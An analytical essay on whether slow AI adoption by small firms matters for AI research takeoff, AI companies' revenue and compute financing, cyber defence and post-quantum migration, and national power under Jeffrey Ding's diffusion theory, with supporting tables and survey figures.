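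The most important uncertainty is about research judgement, or choosing what to try next. Nobody can grade that choice automatically, and it may take months to learn whether it was right. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. That is clear progress, but picking a good next step is much easier than picking a good research programme.

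Erdil and Barnett's claim about value can be true without limiting research speed. If AI research is 1% of the economy, automating it adds little to output directly but could still produce much better AI a year later. Their other argument is stronger. If a researcher's job needs nearly every human ability, AI will be able to do most office work before it can replace researchers. But offices may not have adopted it by then, so AI could automate research while economic growth still looked ordinary, as Kokotajlo expected.

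### What small firms pay towards research

AI companies need customers for revenue, even if they need few for ideas or feedback. The table gives a rough estimate of how much small firms pay for AI, based on the number of US small businesses (those with up to 499 employees) and the adoption rates among Chase's customers. It assumes that every adopter pays $30 a month, the median among Chase customers that paid for AI in 2025.

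| | Businesses | Had ever paid for AI | Adopters | Spending per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With employees | 6.4 million | 26.1% | 1.7 million | $0.6 billion |
| Without employees | 29.8 million | 15.3% | 4.6 million | $1.6 billion |
| Total | 36.2 million | | 6.2 million | $2.2 billion |

The biggest problem with this estimate is that it uses median spending instead of the average, which heavy users pull up. In the JPMorganChase Institute's data, 63% of paying firms spent up to $40 a month, 22% spent $41 to $150 and 16% spent more. If these groups averaged $25, $80 and $300, the overall average would be about $80 a month, and the total would be $6 billion.

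The adoption rates, however, make the estimate too high, because they include firms that paid once and stopped. If half of all adopters have stopped paying, the total is between $1 billion and $3 billion, depending on which monthly figure is right.

The other weaknesses are harder to quantify. The data come from one bank's customers and end in December 2025, and adoption has grown since. The data probably also miss larger small businesses that spend far more than $30, as well as AI bundled into other software. But many of the AI services counted pass on only part of the money to the companies that train models.

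Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026), and OpenAI's was $10 billion (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). Their combined revenue is equivalent to $108 billion a year. Even if all US small-business spending on AI went to these two companies, it would make up about 2% of their revenue on the central estimate and 6% on the high one. Anthropic's quarterly revenue alone grew by over $5 billion between the second and third quarters.

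Signing up the remaining small businesses would do little to change this. If all 36.2 million small businesses paid $30 a month, they would spend $13 billion a year, or 12% of the two companies' current revenue. If they used AI deeply enough to pay $300 a month, they would spend $130 billion a year. Research funding therefore depends much less on how many small businesses subscribe than on whether AI ever does enough of their office work to be worth several hundred dollars a month.

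### How disappointing sales could slow research

AI companies have to order computing power a year or two before they know how much they will sell. Amodei illustrated the risk to Patel with Anthropic's own growth. Its annualized revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was around $10 billion at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, so the company could order $1 trillion a year of computing power to match. But if it did so and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Amodei was fairly confident about when very capable AI would arrive but much less sure how soon the revenue would follow. He thought it could take one or two years, or even five, though he doubted it would be that long.

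He also gave a simplified example of the tradeoff between using computing power for sales and for research. A company pays $100 billion a year for computing power and plans to use half to serve customers and half for research. The half that serves customers brings in $150 billion. The first row of the table is his example, and the other two extend it.

| Demand | Computing power for customers | Revenue | Left for research | Profit |
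| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As planned | $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Half as much | $25 billion | $75 billion | $75 billion | –$25 billion |
| A third more | $67 billion | $200 billion | $33 billion | $100 billion |

Weak demand helps research in the first year, because the company has already paid for its computers and its researchers can use the ones that customers don't need. It hurts research later, when the company has to order more computing power and its investors have just seen a $25 billion loss.

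How much this would slow research depends on how severe the squeeze is and how long it lasts. Amodei said the industry's computing power was growing about threefold a year. If it only doubled each year for two years, it would grow fourfold instead of ninefold, and once the old pace resumed, the industry would be about nine months behind. If it stopped growing for two years, the delay would be two years. Research would probably be delayed by less than this, because each extra dollar of computing power adds less than the one before, and better software could make up for some of the missing computing power.

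METR found that faster growth in training compute wasn't what made Anthropic speed up, but this doesn't show that progress would continue at the same pace if computing power stopped growing. The Decoder reports that computing power still limits the pace even in Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement.

The companies' accounts suggest the risk is real. Fortune reports that Anthropic's quarter-over-quarter revenue growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%. The company had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit in the second quarter. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion, slightly more than its revenue.

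Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is over 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, total revenue after that quarter would pass $895 billion in two years. At 10% a quarter, it would take nearly five. Neither figure accounts for other costs, and the payments are spread over many years, but a fairly ordinary slowdown in growth would make the commitments much harder to meet.

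Much of the money for data centres comes from companies other than the model developers, and more of it is now debt. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble at one company more likely to spread to others. It also judged that share prices still looked high on some measures and depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

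Lenders and shareholders are betting on sales to the whole economy over several years, so they could lose confidence while current sales are still growing fast. They would probably worry most if large customers stopped increasing their spending for a few quarters, because a small number of heavy users account for so much of the spending. Slow adoption by small firms could add to their worries, mainly about long-term revenue. If investors decided that most businesses would never buy more than a $30 subscription, they would expect much less revenue in the 2030s.

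Existing computers would survive a financial crisis. If a developer failed, a richer company or a government could buy its chips cheaply and keep using them for research. But builders could cancel data centres they hadn't started. A crash would therefore delay research takeoff most if progress still depended on ever larger experiments. If AI had already automated most AI research, and r were above 1, the existing computers might be enough for takeoff.

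## Cyberattack, defence and national power: which effects need wide adoption

Slow adoption by small firms does not delay AI's effects on cyberattack, because an attacker needs only one good model. Slow adoption can make the damage worse, since defence depends partly on millions of organisations installing fixes and replacing old encryption. A country's economic power probably depends on wide use of AI, but mainly over decades.

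### How many have to act

| Effect | Who has to act | What slow small firms do to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding flaws in software or cryptography | One developer, agency or criminal group | Nothing |
| Military and intelligence uses | A government and its contractors | Very little |
| Fixing a flaw in cloud software | The supplier | Nothing |
| Fixing a flaw in software that customers run themselves | The supplier, then every customer | Leave the flaw open for longer |
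| Replacing weak encryption | Standards bodies, suppliers and owners of old equipment | Leave some data exposed for longer |
| Raising national productivity | Firms that produce much of the output | Delay it |

The two kinds of defence that small firms can delay depend on how fast those firms install updates and replace equipment, not on whether they use AI. A garage with no AI can be safe if its software is up to date, and AI tools give attackers another target.

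### The cryptography announcement

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are too hard for an attacker to solve. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so the remedy is to switch to standards based on different mathematics. The US standards agency NIST has already approved "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, and the new findings don't affect them.

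OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about the weaknesses first. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the statement as a strong sign that no collapse of cryptography is imminent. That seems reasonable, although outsiders can't check it while the details are secret.

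No customer had access to these models, so the discoveries needed no adoption outside the two companies. Two separate discoveries within months of each other also suggest that other developers could soon make the same ones. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that laboratories outside the United States are doing research too.

Both companies had planned to switch their own systems several years from now, but they now aim to do it in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. They still need months, even though they have some of the best engineers in the world and know exactly what the problem is. Speed matters even if nobody can exploit the weaknesses yet, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later.

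### More flaws on record, few of them exploited

By mid-November 2026, about twice as many new software flaws had been publicly recorded as in all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker listed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. In September, experts were projecting 96,000 for all of 2026.

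VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge in reported flaws to people searching for them with AI. Part of the longer-term growth is because more organisations can now issue the official identifiers, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws.

Attackers use very few of these flaws. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of known exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. That was 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of newly recorded flaws rose by 45%. The additions were equal to 1.4% of the flaws recorded in the period, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

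The 1.4% isn't the chance that attackers will exploit a new flaw, because many of the 495 were older flaws and attackers may not exploit some of this year's until 2028. A better measure is the number of flaws attackers exploit within a month of publication. That was about 200 in the first half of 2026, which Garrity describes as in line with the two previous years. Flaws found with AI also seem no more dangerous than others, since attackers had exploited 14 out of 1,061, or 1.3%.

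Garrity concludes that frontier models currently help defenders more than attackers. But Google's researchers, using a narrower measure, found exploitation rising faster. Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* that they counted 141 flaws both disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about two-thirds more per month. If the number of recorded flaws doubles, the number exploited also doubles, even if the share exploited stays at 1.4%.

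### The race to patch

Google's researchers think most of the increase comes from attackers quickly exploiting flaws that suppliers have already disclosed and fixed. This makes slow patching riskier, because attackers can learn that a flaw exists from the published fix. In February, US officials warned about a flaw that an AI research agent had found on its own in BeyondTrust's software. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more within a week.

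Such speed may be common. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation begins within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). But VulnCheck's median is 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The two companies are probably counting different things, since VulnCheck's list includes flaws that attackers began exploiting long after publication.

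Organisations are slower than this. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), from the telecoms company's annual study of data breaches, covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries. The median time to patch a flaw that attackers were known to be exploiting was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. Organisations patched only 26% of such flaws, CPO Magazine reports. The data end in October 2025, so they predate this year's AI models and the sharp rise in newly recorded flaws.

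The table shows how many organisations are still exposed when attacks begin, assuming that half of the unpatched ones install the patch in each period of the length shown.

| Attacks begin after | Half patch every 43 days | Half patch every 14 days | Half patch every day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 days | 89% | 71% | 1% |
| 30 days | 62% | 23% | 0% |
| 80 days | 28% | 2% | 0% |

Patching three times as fast helps little against attacks that start within a week. Only automatic updates that install within a day or so are fast enough.

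Verizon's 43 days covers organisations of all sizes. For small firms, the best evidence is about policies. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 73% of large British businesses and 56% of medium ones had a policy of applying security updates within 14 days, compared with 34% of all businesses. Nearly all British businesses have fewer than 50 employees, so the rate among those must be about a third. Having a policy isn't the same as patching, though, and a shop whose laptops update automatically may be well protected without one.

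Some equipment can't be updated. One large manufacturer told DSIT that its machines ran on old software that would fail the government's basic security standard. A small workshop with such a machine has less money to replace it.

### How much small firms' weakness matters

Small organisations made up 96% of the ransomware victims in Verizon's data, according to the Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report*. Nearly all organisations are small, so this doesn't mean that a small firm runs a higher risk than a large one. In Britain, 17% of businesses with fewer than 10 employees were victims of cyber crime in a year, compared with 48% of large ones, though larger firms may be better at noticing attacks.

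Most of this crime is phishing, in which criminals trick people into handing over passwords or money, and patching does little to stop it. The crime also usually costs businesses little. The median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach at £0, and among small firms the most expensive 5% of cases cost about £4,000 or more.

Small firms' weak defences matter more when attackers can hit thousands of them at once or use one to reach its customers. In early 2026, a third of the flaws newly known to be exploited were in the software that runs websites, much of it add-ons for WordPress, which is popular with small businesses. Large firms often don't know how exposed their suppliers leave them. Only 48% of large British businesses review the security risks from their immediate suppliers, and 24% look further down the supply chain.

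### Readiness for post-quantum encryption

Even large organisations have mostly not moved to post-quantum encryption. The consultancy PwC found that 21% were putting quantum-resistant measures in place (Townsend, 2026, *Enterprises Struggle to Prepare for AI and Quantum Threats, PwC Says*). In a survey by the security company Axiad, nearly half of enterprises had nobody leading the move (Pogorelec, 2026, *Nearly half of enterprises have no one leading PQC migration*).

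In a third survey, by the security company Sectigo, 38% of respondents had fully assessed their exposure, up from 14% in 2025, but the two years' samples were different (Ivezic, 2026, *State of Crypto Agility 2026*). Only 4% had fully automated the management of their certificates, the digital documents that prove a website or program is genuine. Sectigo and Axiad both sell security products, so they gain if their results worry people.

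There seems to be no comparable survey of small firms. Very few could do the work themselves. In British businesses with fewer than 10 employees, the person responsible for security had a dedicated IT role in only 3% of cases. A café owner won't list the encryption used in the card reader, booking system and router, so the suppliers of those products will have to replace it.

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, found that suppliers already ship post-quantum key exchange (Ivezic, 2026, *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*). Key exchange lets two computers agree on a secret key, so that nobody else can read what they send. Post-quantum digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or made an update, are further behind. This is a problem for a defence based on automatic updates, because a device needs a trustworthy signature to check that an update is genuine.

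### When suppliers protect small firms

Many small firms get protection without deciding anything. When a supplier fixes a flaw in online bookkeeping software, every customer is protected from that flaw as soon as the supplier updates its servers. Phones, browsers and office software mostly update automatically. For *How Cybersecurity Vendors Are Preparing for the Post-Quantum Era*, Poireault (2026) asked over a dozen security companies how they were building NIST's new algorithms into their products. Their customers should eventually receive these algorithms through the same kinds of updates.

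Many small firms also use external security providers. In Britain, 64% of businesses with 10 to 49 employees have one, as do 44% of smaller businesses, up from 39% a year before. One medium-sized construction firm told DSIT that its provider looks for vulnerabilities and fixes them.

A five-person firm that does everything in a browser could finish moving to post-quantum encryption before a bank, because the bank has thousands of its own systems to check. The small firms most likely to lag are those with old routers, specialised machines or a website that a freelancer built years ago.

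Relying on suppliers also carries risks. In Verizon's latest data, the share of breaches involving suppliers and other outside companies rose from 30% to 48%. Customers often accept weak security. One British firm complained to its new supplier that the customer-records software didn't support a second login check, then bought it anyway.

Hurried fixes can also break things. In *Bugmageddon?*, Hendrix and Faler (2026) list outages in a single week in November at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency, and suggest that the rush to patch was a cause. A bad update that reaches millions of firms overnight can stop them all at once.

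Central updating is still a much better defence than waiting for each owner to act. With it, slow small firms add to the risk mainly through software and equipment that nobody else maintains for them.

### Ding's case that power depends on diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries have become great powers more by spreading general-purpose technologies (GPTs) through their whole economies than by inventing them first. He made this argument in a 2023 ChinaTalk interview, *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*. A country whose productivity keeps growing faster than its rivals' becomes richer than they are and can turn that wealth into military strength.

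| Period | Who pulled ahead | What others tend to stress | What Ding stresses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial Revolution | Britain, over France and the Netherlands | Cotton textiles and great inventors | Iron machinery in many industries |
| 1870–1914 | The US, over Britain and Germany | Germany's lead in chemicals | Interchangeable parts, used in everything from sewing machines to bicycles |
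| Cold War | The US, over the Soviet Union | Soviet scientists and research spending | The planned economy's failure to spread computers |
| 1980s and 1990s | The US, over Japan | Japan's success in electronics and chip components | Japan's slower adoption of computers |

In three of the four cases, the outcome depended on how widespread ordinary engineering skill was. Besides James Watt, Britain had many mechanics who could install and adapt the new machines. American land-grant universities trained mechanical engineers nationwide. Japan built a few excellent centres for software engineering but trained too few programmers overall, and it was less open to foreign ones. The Soviet Union, the exception, had plenty of people with doctorates in science and engineering, but central planning kept their advances from spreading.

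The theory is about long periods. Ding says revolutionary technologies often took four or five decades to have their full effect. If one country's economy grows by 2.5% a year and another's by 2%, the first grows about 2.5% relative to the second in five years and 22% in 40 years.

Ding believes small and medium firms drive most productivity growth, which would make their adoption of AI important to national power. But evidence from American retail suggests that technology can also spread when chains replace small shops. A country can therefore spread a technology widely even if many of its existing small firms never adopt it.

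### Objections to the theory

Four cases can't establish much, because many other things differed between the countries. The US and the Soviet Union had opposite economic systems, and Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy also contributed to Japan's stagnation. Causation could also run the other way, since a rich country can afford to train more engineers.

Teddy Collins, who co-hosted the interview and had worked at DeepMind, distinguished technical skill from the willingness to rebuild workplaces around a new technology. Ding agreed that both matter but prefers to study skill, partly because willingness is hard to measure. For small firms, willingness may matter more than skill because owners have so little time to reorganise.

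The other host, Jordan Schneider, thought diffusion might be faster this time, because today's economies have national markets and plenty of venture capital. Schneider also worried that very fast change would provoke a political backlash that stops it.

Some kinds of power don't depend on productivity. The US built the atomic bomb in one government project, and the bomb changed the balance of power in 1945 without spreading through the economy. AI that can break codes or find flaws in an enemy's networks could have a similar effect. If such abilities decide a conflict within five years, a productivity advantage that takes 40 years to build would come too late to affect the outcome.

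AI may also weaken this mechanism by supplying the skill that firms need to adopt AI. In 2023 Ding recommended training many more average AI engineers, for example at community colleges, to adapt existing models to particular industries. Models now do much of that work. If they can do nearly all of it, a country short of engineers could rent the skill instead. The limits on adoption would then be the supply of chips to run the models and firms' willingness to change, which is Collins's second factor.

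Ding also mentions vouchers to help small companies learn from leading ones. Britain's software vouchers had discouraging results, reaching fewer than 1% of the intended firms.

### Small firms in the US, Europe and China

Neither the US nor Europe had much of a lead in AI adoption among small firms in late 2025, which matters if wide adoption does decide economic power. The table compares official surveys from roughly the same period. The British figures come from DSIT's security survey, and the rate for small firms is based on the assumption that medium and large firms are about 3% of the total.

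| | Small firms using AI | Firms with 250 or more employees using AI | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US | about 17% | about 37% | Winter 2025–26 |
| Britain | about 20% | 45% | August to December 2025 |
| EU | 17% (10 to 49 employees) | 55% | 2025 |

Differences of three points between small firms in different economies mean little, because the surveys word their questions differently. The EU figure also leaves out the smallest firms, which probably use AI less. In AI use, small firms in all three economies are much closer to each other than to large firms in their own economy.

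The executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues, which asked the same question in each country, puts the US ahead of Britain and Germany. But its rates give large firms more weight, and the official surveys put large EU firms ahead of large American ones, so the two kinds of survey give conflicting results about who leads.

Comparable rates for small Chinese firms are hard to find. In 2023 Ding thought China was worse at spreading technologies than at inventing them, but that judgement couldn't account for how Chinese firms have used AI since.
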